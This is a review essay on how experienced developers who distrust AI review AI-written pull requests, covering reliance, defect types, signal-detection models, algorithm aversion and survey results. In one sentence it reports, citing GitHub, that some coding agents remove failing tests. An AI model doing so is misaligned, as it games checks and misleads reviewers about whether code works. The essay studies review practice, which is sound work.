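# How experts who distrust AI review AI-written code: under-reliance and selective scrutiny

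## Code review, trust and reliance

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before the change becomes part of it. Software teams use it to catch mistakes and to keep code understandable for later maintainers. Changes used to come from colleagues or volunteers. As AI writes a growing share of code, they often come from coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, edit files, run commands and submit code with little step-by-step direction.

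Many developers distrust AI-written code. Distrust may be useful in a reviewer, but suspicious readers can search hard for the faults they expect and miss others, or see faults in code that has none. Whether skilled reviewers do this with AI-written code is an empirical question. Answering it requires care with the words "trust" and "reliance", which researchers have used in several senses.

### Reviewing a pull request

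Most code review today happens through pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that someone must review before the project merges them into its shared code. The reviewer sees a title, the author's description, any earlier discussion and a "diff", which marks each added and removed line. The reviewer can comment on single lines and then chooses one of three decisions. As GitHub, the code-hosting site, defines them, "comment" leaves feedback without approving or objecting, "approve" signals that the change is ready to merge, and "request changes" marks points that the author should deal with first. The author usually revises the code and the reviewer looks again, sometimes over several rounds.

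Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that reviewers rarely see which lines of code a machine wrote. They infer it from the description, the tests, the commits and the contributor's behaviour. To remove this uncertainty, some experimenters add a provenance label, a notice of whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

The reviewer sees the diff alongside the results of automated tests, which are small programs that run part of the code and check whether it does what it should. According to GitHub's *About status checks*, a project can require certain checks to pass before a merge. A pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because GitHub displays a skipped check as a "Success", even if the check is required, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* also warns that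 some agents remove failing tests.

Reviewers differ a good deal in how much of a change they take in. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers do 25 reviews from their own work queues. In 23 of the reviews, the reviewer gathered context from the title and description or from linked discussions before inspecting the code. Reviewers read small changes from top to bottom. They broke large ones into chunks, or sorted the parts by difficulty and decided where to focus. They tried out the code themselves in only four reviews. They approved five changes, requested revisions to eleven and left comments on nine. One team lead admitted that he trusts the automated tests when a pull request is really big.

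Google splits the reviewer's job into three approvals, though one person often gives all of them. A fellow engineer checks that the code is correct and easy to understand, an owner of that part of the codebase checks that it belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language checks that it follows the company's conventions. Google considers understandable code, more than correct code, the main benefit of review, and by that standard a reviewer who looks only for bugs leaves out much of the job.

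### Functional, maintainability and security defects

A functional defect makes the program behave wrongly. The Python line `pages = total_items // page_size` rounds down, so a list of 101 items at ten to a page gets ten pages and the last item is left out. A maintainability defect doesn't affect behaviour but makes the code harder to change later. An example is adding `def fmt_day(d): return d.strftime("%Y-%m-%d")` to a project that already has a `format_date` function with the same body. A security defect exposes the program to attack. The line `return db.get_invoice(request.args["id"])` returns any customer's invoice to anyone who enters its number.

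All three can be silent defects, which trigger no failed test or error message. GitHub's guide tells reviewers to look for similar faults in agents' work: off-by-one page counts, helper functions that duplicate existing ones, and missing permission checks. Some researchers classify security flaws as functional defects, but security deserves its own category here because a reviewer can confirm that a function fetches the right invoice without checking who requested it.

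Reviewers mostly raise maintainability problems and rarely raise security ones. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified the defects that reviewers had pointed out in 2,269 pull requests from open projects. About 65% concerned maintainability, which in this count includes requests for more tests. Some 34% were functional defects other than security, and only 0.63% concerned security or privacy. An older classification by Mäntylä and Lassenius, which *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) used as a model for planting defects, put 77% of the issues under "evolvability", a common term for maintainability, and 23% under functional faults.

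These percentages describe what reviewers noticed and are a poor guide to the problems actually in the code. Zheng and colleagues discarded pull requests that later turned out to have introduced a bug. That was sensible for building a clean benchmark, but it removed some of the cases in which reviewers had missed something. The tiny share for security could mean that the code had few security defects or that few reviewers were looking for them.

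### From attitude to outcome

Trust is how strongly reviewers expect the code to be right before they check it. It is separate from how much effort they then spend and what range of defects they check for. After checking, they accept or reject the code. Whether that decision was right depends on whether the code is correct, which they may never learn.

Researchers have often conflated trust with reliance. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, found that studies of programming tools tend to equate trust with the rate at which developers accept the AI's suggestions. Acceptance rate is a bad proxy for trust because a developer may accept a suggestion under time pressure without trusting it, and many developers who distrust the accuracy of AI assistants use them anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to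 Appropriate Reliance*, make the same distinction for AI advice in general, defining trust as what people feel about a system and reliance as what they observably do with its output. A trust rating does not show whether people relied on the output that deserved it.

A review can also take a lot of effort and still be narrow. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed some reviews that aimed at a full understanding of the change, some that covered only selected aspects, some that covered only selected sections, and some that were superficial. A reviewer can concentrate hard on selected aspects for an hour and never check permissions or look for duplicated code.

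Selective scrutiny is hard to measure, even with eye-tracking. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 practitioners human-written code with some passages falsely labelled as AI-written. The participants rested their eyes longer on the labelled passages, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers take as a sign of thoroughness, did not change. Twelve participants applied different criteria to the labelled code, and the other twenty reported no change. Neither eye measure reveals which kinds of defect a person had in mind, since someone can look at a line for a long time while thinking only about its arithmetic.

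Low trust can be justified. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as calibrated when it matches the machine's real abilities, so a reviewer who expects little of an agent that often fails is well calibrated. The paper distinguishes misuse, which is relying on a machine inappropriately, from disuse, which is rejecting what it can do. It also describes two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. A developer who formed an opinion of AI code some years ago and has hardly revised it, although the systems have improved greatly, has low-resolution trust. Specificity is how closely trust follows the particular system or situation, for instance whether a reviewer trusts an agent with date formatting but doubts it on access control.

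### Four outcomes of one review

Suppose a coding agent submits a pull request that lets an online shop's customers download their invoices. The new function should check that the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. The tests pass with or without this check, because in every test the customer requests their own invoice.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound version** | Right decision: customers get the feature | Under-reliance: the reviewer holds up or redoes working code |
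| **Defective version** | Over-reliance: customers can read each other's invoices | Right decision: the agent or its user must add the check |

The table defines over-reliance and under-reliance by outcome. Rahman and colleagues define them partly by the reviewer's conduct. For them, over-reliance is approving plausible code without adequate scrutiny, and under-reliance is rejecting a useful contribution despite sufficient evidence. A reviewer who studies the defective version carefully, misses the fault and approves it has over-relied by the table's definition but not by theirs. Outcomes are easier to score than conduct in an experiment, because the researcher knows which version is defective.

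Even so, a reviewer can make the right decision for the wrong reason, such as rejecting the defective version over a badly chosen variable name without noticing the missing check. That rejection counts as a success in the table, but the reviewer may well approve the leak once the agent has changed the name. To detect selective scrutiny, researchers therefore have to record which defects reviewers found as well as what they decided. Real reviews also contain many partial decisions, such as a "comment" that neither accepts nor rejects the code, and Lee and See cautioned that reliance is usually a matter of degree.

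A reviewer can accept a sensible share of AI-written changes without judging them well. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows an AI from how well the person can tell its good output from its bad. If 80 of an agent's 100 changes are sound, and a wary reviewer rejects 20 of the 100 without being able to tell which are defective, then on average 16 of the rejected changes will be sound and 4 defective, and another 16 defective changes will be accepted. The reviewer's acceptance rate still matches the share of sound changes exactly. Someone who accepted everything would let in all 20 defects but reject no sound changes. The wary reviewer therefore stops four more defects but rejects 16 sound changes, which is worthwhile only if accepting a defect does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a sound change. In a payment system,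 it may well do so.

### Judging AI's code and judging AI's comments

Developers also have to judge comments from AI systems that review code. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments from the review tool CodeRabbit to which a developer had replied. Developers rejected 56.3% of them and accepted 36.4%; the rest led to discussion. Many of the comments were wrong, redundant or irrelevant, so the rejections should not be read as under-reliance. The figures also exclude comments that received no reply, which made up more than 90% of those CodeRabbit had attached to code in the same projects.

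Findings of this kind do not apply to the review of AI-written code, because distrust has the opposite effect there. A developer who distrusts AI may dismiss a correct warning and let a defect into the software. When the same developer reviews AI-written code, distrust may instead lead them to reject sound work, which delays the software but does not make it less safe.

### Four claims to test

The idea that experts who distrust AI review AI-written code more closely but more narrowly contains four claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

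| Claim | Data that would support it | Data that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled developers distrust AI-written code more | They rate it below comparable human code, and the gap grows with skill | Equal ratings, or an equally wide gap among novices |
| Distrust makes them check harder | Reviewers with lower trust spend longer on the same code, or run it more often | No difference in effort, or quick rejection after little reading |
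| The extra checking is narrower | They look for and find more defects of some kinds, with no gain or a loss for others | Similar gains for every kind of defect |
| The narrowing causes missed defect types and false alarms | Reviewers whose checks narrow miss more of the neglected defects and object more often to sound code | Misses and false alarms stay level or fall |

Skill is hard to measure. Most studies count years of experience, which is not the same as ability. For example, Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues looked for reviewers who had long experience or whom others recommended, and one of their ten had been programming for only three years. Research on reliance in other fields offers little help, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

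"Narrower" can mean two things. A reviewer might give AI-written code all the usual checks and add extra ones only for logic errors, so the extra effort is narrow but no check is weaker than it would be for human-written code. Or the reviewer might focus so much on logic errors that they check for duplication or permissions problems less carefully than usual. Only in the second case would distrust make reviewers miss defects they would otherwise have caught. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs detection rates for each kind of defect, both for code reviewers believe an AI wrote and for code they believe a person wrote.

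Why reviewers treat AI-written changes differently is the hardest thing to establish. In real projects, these changes may differ from human ones in size and quality, so reviewers may be responding to the code rather than its author. An experimenter can remove that difference by showing every reviewer the same code and randomly labeling it as AI-written or human-written. The label changes who reviewers think wrote the code, but it changes their trust only if they already have a view about AI, so the experimenter should also measure trust.

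The test materials must also include sound code so that the experimenter can count false alarms, and the experimenter needs a rule for what counts as a false alarm. A request for a clearer name, for example, may be a fair point or a matter of taste. The experimenter could use Google's guidance to its engineers, under which reviewers may propose an alternative if it makes the code easier to understand or work better, but should not raise mere preferences.

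## Why distrust could narrow a reviewer's search

Distrust may lead a reviewer to object on weaker evidence, or to look in different places and so notice different things. These two effects look alike to an observer, but signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people and machines tell signals from noise, describes them with separate numbers.

### Objecting more readily

Suppose that reading a change leaves a reviewer with some level of doubt. Defective changes raise more doubt on average than sound ones, but a sound change that looks odd can raise more doubt than a defective one that looks fine. The simplest version of the theory assumes that doubt follows a bell curve for each group and that the two curves are equally wide. The reviewer objects whenever the doubt passes a threshold. Objecting to a defective change is a hit, and objecting to a sound one is a false alarm.

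Two numbers describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It is zero for someone who cannot tell good code from bad. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. At c = 0 the reviewer leans neither way, and a negative c means objecting on weaker evidence. The two rates follow:

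hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 checks 100 changes from a coding agent, 10 of them defective. At c = 0 the hit rate is Φ(0.75), or 77%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−0.75), or 23%. On average, the reviewer catches 7.7 of the defective changes and wrongly flags 20.4 of the 90 sound ones. The table compares this reviewer with one who is only more suspicious and one who is only more perceptive.

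| Reviewer | d' | c | Defective changes caught (of 10) | Sound changes flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.5 | 0 | 7.7 | 20.4 |
| More suspicious | 1.5 | −0.5 | 8.9 | 36.1 |
| More perceptive | 2.0 | 0 | 8.4 | 14.3 |

Suspicion alone increases both hits and false alarms. The suspicious reviewer catches 1.2 more defects than the neutral one but objects to 15.7 more sound changes, or about 13 for each extra defect. The perceptive reviewer catches more defects than the neutral one and objects to fewer sound changes. An experimenter who counted only the defects found would still rank the suspicious reviewer highest.

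Suspicion can still be rational, because the best threshold depends on how common defects are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, c = 0 is best for this reviewer when 10% of changes are defective, and c = −0.5 is best when about 19% are. A reviewer with good reason to think an agent gets one change in five wrong should object more readily. Expecting almost no defects is dangerous too. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes work by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which searchers' detection rate fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of cases with a target dropped from 50% to 1%.

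### Noticing different things

Narrowing changes a reviewer's sensitivity differently for different kinds of defect. Suppose logic errors and design errors are equally common, and a reviewer with a neutral criterion (c = 0) starts with a sensitivity (d') of 1.5 for both, which gives a hit rate of 77%. The reviewer expects AI to get the logic wrong, so they trace every calculation and skim the structure. If d' rises to 2.0 for logic errors and falls to 1.0 for design errors, the hit rates become 84% and 69%. The average is still about 77%, but the reviewer now misses 31% of design errors instead of 23%.

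The average hit rate can rise even when a reviewer misses more defects of one kind. If the same reviewer also becomes suspicious about logic, with c at −0.5 for logic errors only, the hit rate for logic errors rises to 93% and the average to 81%. A team that tracked only the average would conclude that distrust had improved its reviews, although it was missing over a third more design errors.

A reviewer who isn't thinking about design will probably say nothing about it. In the model with c at 0, however, a reviewer who judges design poorly raises more false alarms about it, because poor judgement produces mistakes in both directions. A higher criterion fits the likely behaviour better. At c = 0.5 and d' = 1.0, the reviewer catches only 50% of design errors and flags 16% of sound designs. A reviewer may overflag logic while hardly mentioning design, so false alarms need sorting by subject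 as much as hits do.

### Why expectations might steer attention

The simplest reason is that review time is limited. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research describes code review as cognitively demanding and limited by attention. A reviewer who spends ten minutes following the arithmetic has ten fewer minutes to look for an existing function that does the same job. However, a distrustful reviewer may allow more time for the review, and then a lack of time narrows the search only if the extra checks take longer than the time added.

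Expectations may also guide the search itself. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, reviewed experiments in which people looked for more than one target. In a simulated baggage check by Biggs and colleagues, with close to 100 possible targets, people who had found one item missed a second less often if it resembled the first in colour or category. Radiologists call the proposed mechanism "perceptual set", meaning that finding one kind of abnormality primes the searcher to look for more of the same kind. Perceptual set can't fully explain the misses, because searchers also missed second items identical to the first.

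These searchers got their expectation from something they had just seen. A code reviewer who expects logic errors from AI already has that expectation before reading any code, and it may affect the search differently. Some experiments have tested the effect of expectations on code review directly, by priming reviewers with one kind of bug.

A reviewer may also stop searching too soon. In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that readers who found one abnormality in an image often missed others. They thought this happened because readers felt they had finished, and called it satisfaction of search. According to Adamo and colleagues, such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology.

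In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the stopping explanation by hiding semi-transparent faces, some easy to see and others faint, in photographs of forests. Sixty people without radiological training found 58.3% of the faint faces when these were alone in the scene, but 48.1% when the scene also contained an easy one. Among 18 radiologists, the rate fell from 68.5% to 50.0%. The group of radiologists was small and about half were still in training, but their results give no sign that professional practice at searching images protects against the effect.

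The untrained searchers also stopped sooner after finding a face. They searched for 12.8 seconds when they had found the easy face and missed the faint one, compared with 16.5 seconds when they had missed the only face there was. People who tended to keep looking after a first find showed less of the effect. Early stopping seems to be one cause, but not the only one. In an older study by Berbaum and colleagues, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, but still missed more of the abnormalities. Cain and Mitroff found that removing the first target from the display once people had found it reduced later misses, which suggests that keeping it in mind uses some of the capacity needed to find the next.

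In code review, the equivalent would be a developer who expects a logic error, finds one, and clicks "request changes" without reading the permissions. Hollingworth and colleagues note that satisfaction of search is especially harmful when the first abnormality is a false positive and the missed one is malignant. Suspicious reviewers raise more false alarms, so they have more opportunities to stop early after a false alarm. But a pull request usually comes back after revision, which gives the reviewer a second chance that a radiologist may not get.

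Distrust could also widen a reviewer's search. In an experiment by Stothart and Brockmole, people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first. A reviewer who believes that AI-written code is full of faults may likewise treat the first bug as a sign of more to come. The effect depends on whether the reviewer expects more faults of every kind or more of one kind. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends that people reading mammograms survey the images systematically before concentrating on the main finding. This remedy for stopping early would suit either kind of reviewer.

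### Disuse and algorithm aversion

Researchers have separately studied what leads people into disuse, the rejection of machine output that would have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, linked disuse to false alarms. Lee and See added that disuse can sustain itself, because people who distrust a machine don't use it and so learn little about what it can do. A code reviewer at least reads what the agent wrote, but one who rejects or rewrites a sound change never finds out that the original would have worked.

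The best-known experiments on the subject are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five studies, almost 2,400 people predicted either business students' performance from their application data or US states' rank by number of departing airline passengers. In four of the studies, the researchers varied what participants saw beforehand: a statistical model's forecasts with the true answers, the results of human forecasts, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's (in most of the studies, their own).

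The model was better every time, and people who had watched it at work were less likely to choose it. The largest study had 1,036 participants, and its data appear by group in *Reproducing the original findings*, a later reanalysis:

| What participants had seen | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54% |
| Their own forecasts only | 60% |
| The model's forecasts only | 44% |
| Both | 42% |

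In that study, the model's average error was about half the participants' own. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own larger mistakes did not consistently lower their confidence in themselves. By analogy, a memorable bug would reduce a code reviewer's trust in an agent more than the same bug would reduce their trust in a colleague.

The analogy is limited because these participants had to accept or refuse all of the model's forecasts before seeing them, while a reviewer can inspect each change and ask for corrections. That freedom may reduce aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) report that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify the output even slightly.

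People may judge AI's mistakes harshly partly because AI is not the usual way of doing the job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 people about a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. When the story presented human officers as the usual method, people rated the algorithm's failure at 5.01 on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, and the officer's identical failure at 4.23. When it presented algorithms as the usual method, the ratings were 4.91 for the algorithm and 4.60 for the officer. If the same holds in software, reviewers should judge agents' mistakes less harshly as AI-written code becomes the norm.

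Later work has made the original effect look less dependable. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues ran two preregistered studies in which participants learned that an algorithm was good but not perfect, which should produce aversion. Participants instead gave its advice more weight than identical advice from a human. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) used a task closer to the reviewer's. She asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. She found no evidence of aversion in those evaluations.

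Pooled results fall between these extremes. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found that consumers had a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied widely by setting, and they think it was often an artefact of study methods. According to MIT Sloan's summary of another meta-analysis, which covered more than 160 studies, people avoided AI when they thought it less capable than humans, and preferred it when they thought it more capable and the task needed no personal touch.

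The stakes may matter as well. *When it really matters* (2026) found in a laboratory experiment that when a decision was important, people became less willing to use an algorithm that clearly outperformed a human expert. On this evidence, a general dislike of machines is a weak predictor of how developers will review code. Their views about what AI does badly, and how much harm a mistake would do, are more promising predictors.

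### Experts who discount all advice

Few of these participants were experts in the task, but Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on an algorithm and performed worse as a result. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) examines the same question in professionals, and its results show why distrust of AI is hard to distinguish from confidence in oneself.

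In the experiments, participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The "weight on advice" is the distance they moved towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 154 has moved 4 of the 13 pounds, a weight on advice of 31%. That is typical, but people would usually be more accurate if they averaged their own guess with that of another randomly chosen person, a weight of 50%.

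Lay people preferred advice from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph, then all received the same advice, which was off by one pound. On average, they moved their estimates 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people.

Logg and colleagues then compared 301 lay people with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups made the weight estimate and three forecasts, about Tesla's car deliveries, sanctions over cyber attacks and the timing of Brexit. The lay people again relied more on advice from an algorithm than from a person, while the professionals relied little on either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from a person, but the lay people did better when it came from an algorithm, because the professionals had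 discounted useful information.

The comparison has weaknesses. All but three of the professionals were men, and the two groups probably differed in more than expertise. The advice was also poor on one forecast, giving a 12% chance to sanctions that did happen, so ignoring it there did no harm. Still, the professionals' even-handedness suggests that senior developers who reject a lot of AI-written code may be just as hard on their colleagues' code. Only a comparison with human-written changes can show whether they single out AI.

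Reviewing also differs from taking advice because reviewers rarely write their own version of a change first. They therefore have less to defend than the professionals, who had committed to an answer before hearing anyone else's, and this could weaken the effect. An experienced reviewer may still have a firm idea of how the code should look.

### The case for automation bias

Other research suggests that reviewers will accept code too readily, even if they say they are wary. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check their output less. Complacency, a closely related idea, is the tendency to stop monitoring a system closely once it has usually been right.

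Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, applies automation bias to code. People make errors of commission when they accept something wrong in the machine's output, such as a duplicated routine, and errors of omission when they fail to notice something missing, such as a test or error handler. He argues that AI makes both more likely because language models generate probable text, so even their faulty code looks right, whereas a human author's mistake may be obvious to a reviewer who thinks differently. He adds that developers who write code themselves must understand it to make progress, while nothing forces a reviewer to understand an AI-written change that has passed its tests. He argues from general psychology and doesn't report an experiment on code reviewers.

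In signal-detection terms, complacency raises the threshold, c. At c = 0.5 and d' = 1.5, the reviewer of those 100 changes would catch only 6.0 of the 10 defective ones while flagging 9.5 of the 90 sound ones. Plausible-looking faults lower d', and suspicion can't make up for that because it only moves the threshold.

If complacency is the main danger, some distrust should help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found in experiments set in a medical context that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. Evidence from real projects on whether reviewers grow complacent is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues cite one study in which individual reviewers' oversight of agents weakened over time, but in their own data the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell.

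Distrust and automation bias can also occur in the same review. In the agent's pull request that lets customers download their invoices, a developer who suspects AI of bad arithmetic might trace every calculation and object to a correct rounding rule, but miss a flaw in the access control because they trust the passing tests. That developer under-relies on the agent's arithmetic and over-relies on its handling of permissions. If the developer withdraws the objection after a discussion and approves the change, the project will have a record of careful review for code that leaks customers' invoices.

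## Surveys of who distrusts AI-written code and how they say they check it

### Trust by years of experience

Experienced developers say they distrust AI tools slightly more than newer developers do. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked people how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output in their development work:

| Experience | Highly trust | Somewhat trust | Somewhat distrust | Highly distrust | Respondents |
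|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to code | 6.1% | 31.3% | 24.2% | 19.7% | 2,781 |
| 1–5 years of work | 3.0% | 31.1% | 25.7% | 17.5% | 6,254 |
| 5–10 years | 2.8% | 30.3% | 26.1% | 19.7% | 5,931 |
| More than 10 years | 2.5% | 28.6% | 26.7% | 20.7% | 12,908 |

The rest, about a fifth of each group, took neither side.

The two kinds of distrust add up to 43% among developers with one to five years of work experience and 47% among those with more than ten. In samples this large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but four percentage points is too small a gap to predict more than a little about any one developer. Distrust also doesn't rise steadily with experience. People still learning to code were as likely to highly distrust AI as developers with five to ten years of experience, though they were also more than twice as likely to highly trust it.

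Part of the difference may come from how much people use the tools. Among the most experienced developers, 47% used AI daily, compared with 56% of early-career developers. The most experienced were also more likely to say that they didn't use AI for complex tasks or didn't know how well it handled them. Among developers who rated the tools on complex tasks, 49% of the most experienced and 48% of the early-career ones called them bad or very poor, although slightly fewer of the most experienced called them good.

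The trust question also left out human-written code, so the answers cannot show whether these developers single out AI.

The respondents were not a random sample. As Our World in Data notes, the survey is open to everybody, and Stack Overflow publicizes it mostly through its own site, blog and email list. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells "verified" programming knowledge to companies as a way to make AI more trustworthy, and it acknowledges in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) that people now visit the site less for simple questions.

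Comparisons over time are less reliable than they look because the published figures for a single year differ. The share of people who trusted AI in 2025 is 33% on the results page, but 29% in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which describes a fall from 40% in previous years. Stack Overflow (2026) gives 31% for 2025 and reports that more than 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI's output.

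That apparent leap came after the question changed. In 2025 people chose from a scale from high trust to high distrust, but in 2026 they chose between statements, four of which began with "I trust it". Of 14,304 respondents, 48% said they trusted AI when they could easily verify the output, 16% for low-risk work only, and 16% for many tasks but not important decisions. Only 7% trusted it for important decisions as well, and 12% did not trust it for most work. Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could pick the most popular answer in 2026 without having changed their mind. Both years also included a similar question about whether people viewed AI tools favourably, and the share who did rose only from 60% to 62%.

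The 2026 overview combines all respondents' answers about trust, so it does not show whether experienced developers still differ from others. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports on a shorter survey from March, in which experienced developers still turned to technical documentation first, while early-career and mid-career developers might start with AI. Lack of trust was a barrier to learning with AI for 47% of weekly AI users, compared with 38% of daily users. This difference may arise because familiarity builds trust or because people who trust AI use it more.

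### The drop in trust from human to AI pull requests

Rahman and colleagues ran a better test in a survey published in October 2026, asking the same reviewers matched questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mainly by AI. They recruited 239 practitioners from 31 countries by emailing developers active in open-source projects and posting on LinkedIn. Of these, 58% had developed software for more than seven years, and 49% had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

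Before reading the code, 53% of respondents had high or very high trust in a human pull request, and 16% had the same trust in an AI one. Individually, 64.9% trusted the AI pull request less than the human one, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI one more. The typical respondent rated trust in the AI pull request one point lower on a five-point scale.

The median drop was one point at every level of experience, whether the researchers measured experience by years of development, years of reviewing or number of AI pull requests reviewed. The drop was slightly smaller among people who had reviewed more AI pull requests, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

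This result is compatible with Stack Overflow's small difference. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 139 people with more than seven years of development experience and 100 with less. With groups that size, a difference of up to about 12 percentage points in the share who trust AI less could easily be due to chance, so the survey would probably miss a true difference of four points. Although neither survey measured skill, together they suggest that distrust of AI-written code is common among developers generally and that experience adds little to it.

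The method may have exaggerated the drop. Every question about a human pull request appeared just above the matching question about an AI one, which encourages people to look for a contrast. Respondents could still give the same answer to both, and about a quarter did so when asked about trust. They may also have been thinking of AI pull requests that were riskier or worse than the human ones, in which case the drop reflects the code as well as who wrote it.

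Much of the lost trust seems to concern the author. When judging human pull requests, 78% of respondents considered the author's track record and 60% considered the author's experience, neither of which an AI agent has in the usual sense. For AI pull requests, 58% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, but only 32% considered the reputation of the AI tool.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, heard a similar account when they interviewed 24 developers at a large software company. One reviewer used to check code less strictly when it came from people known to write working code. That reviewer now checks everyone's work as if an intern had written it, because it is no longer clear how much of a change its author wrote or understood. The reviewer therefore trusts colleagues' code less as well,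 and a survey that compares AI pull requests with human ones would miss this loss of trust.

### Stricter standards for approval

Rahman and colleagues next asked reviewers what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For human pull requests, the most common answer was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%), followed by being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves (28.5%). For AI pull requests, their own reasoning came first (55.2%) and tests second (23.8%).

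The next question described a situation reviewers often face, in which one part of a change is probably correct but they can't verify it in the time they have.

| Usual response | Human pull request | AI pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

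Of the respondents whose two answers the researchers could rank by strictness, 41% were stricter with AI, 12% were less strict and 47% did not change.

The wording held the level of doubt roughly constant, yet more people would block the AI change, which in signal-detection terms looks like a lower threshold for objecting. The questionnaire contained no code, so we can't tell whether they would be right. Suppose 100 reviewers each review one such AI change, 90 of the changes are sound, and the reviewers can't tell which. Blocking at the rate reported for AI changes instead of the rate for human ones would hold up about 22 more sound changes and stop two or three more defective ones. If half the changes were defective, the extra blocks would fall equally on sound and defective changes.

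Blocking is also less of a setback than outright rejection if the author can resolve the doubt quickly. Respondents had some reason to expect this to be harder with AI-written code, since several complained in their written answers that the person submitting the code could not explain it.

### Different checks, but not more of them

Of the respondents, 61% said they required more evidence for AI pull requests, and 51% ticked an option, offered only for AI, saying that they applied stricter scrutiny. But they did not list more ways of checking AI code on average. For verifying complicated logic, they listed an average of 2.90 active strategies for AI code and 3.03 for human code, a difference that could be due to chance. While 22% listed more strategies for AI code, 30% listed fewer.

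The stricter scrutiny may still have been real despite this mismatch, because a person can apply the same checks more carefully. But people may also misjudge how they review, as the eye-tracking results of Khojah and colleagues suggest.

Respondents said they used different strategies to review AI code and human code. For AI code, 65% ran or inspected tests, compared with 52% for human code, and 21% rewrote part of the logic themselves, compared with 11%. Fewer asked the author or prompter to clarify AI code (50%) than human code (71%). While 53% would trust the author's reasoning for human code, only 15% would trust AI output if its tests passed, but these two figures are hard to compare because the wording differed.

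Respondents thus ran tests on AI code more often but were less willing to accept passing tests as a reason to approve it. Rahman and colleagues see no contradiction, since a test can help a reviewer investigate a change without justifying its approval, especially if the AI that wrote the code also wrote the test and made the same wrong assumption in both. More people also relied on their own reasoning before approving AI code, yet fewer said they simulated the code in their heads (46%, down from 56%). These answers are harder to reconcile, but perhaps people reasoned about the code while running it.

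The strongest evidence for narrowing comes from respondents' rankings of eight activities by how much of their review time each took, from most (1) to least (8). The table shows the average ranks.

| Activity | Human pull request | AI pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding intent from the description | 2.98 | 4.01 |
| Reasoning about complicated logic | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Inspecting the surrounding code and context | 3.86 | 3.42 |
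| Checking tests for risky behaviour | 3.87 | 3.38 |
| Weighing design and maintainability | 4.75 | 5.30 |
| Writing feedback | 5.25 | 6.06 |
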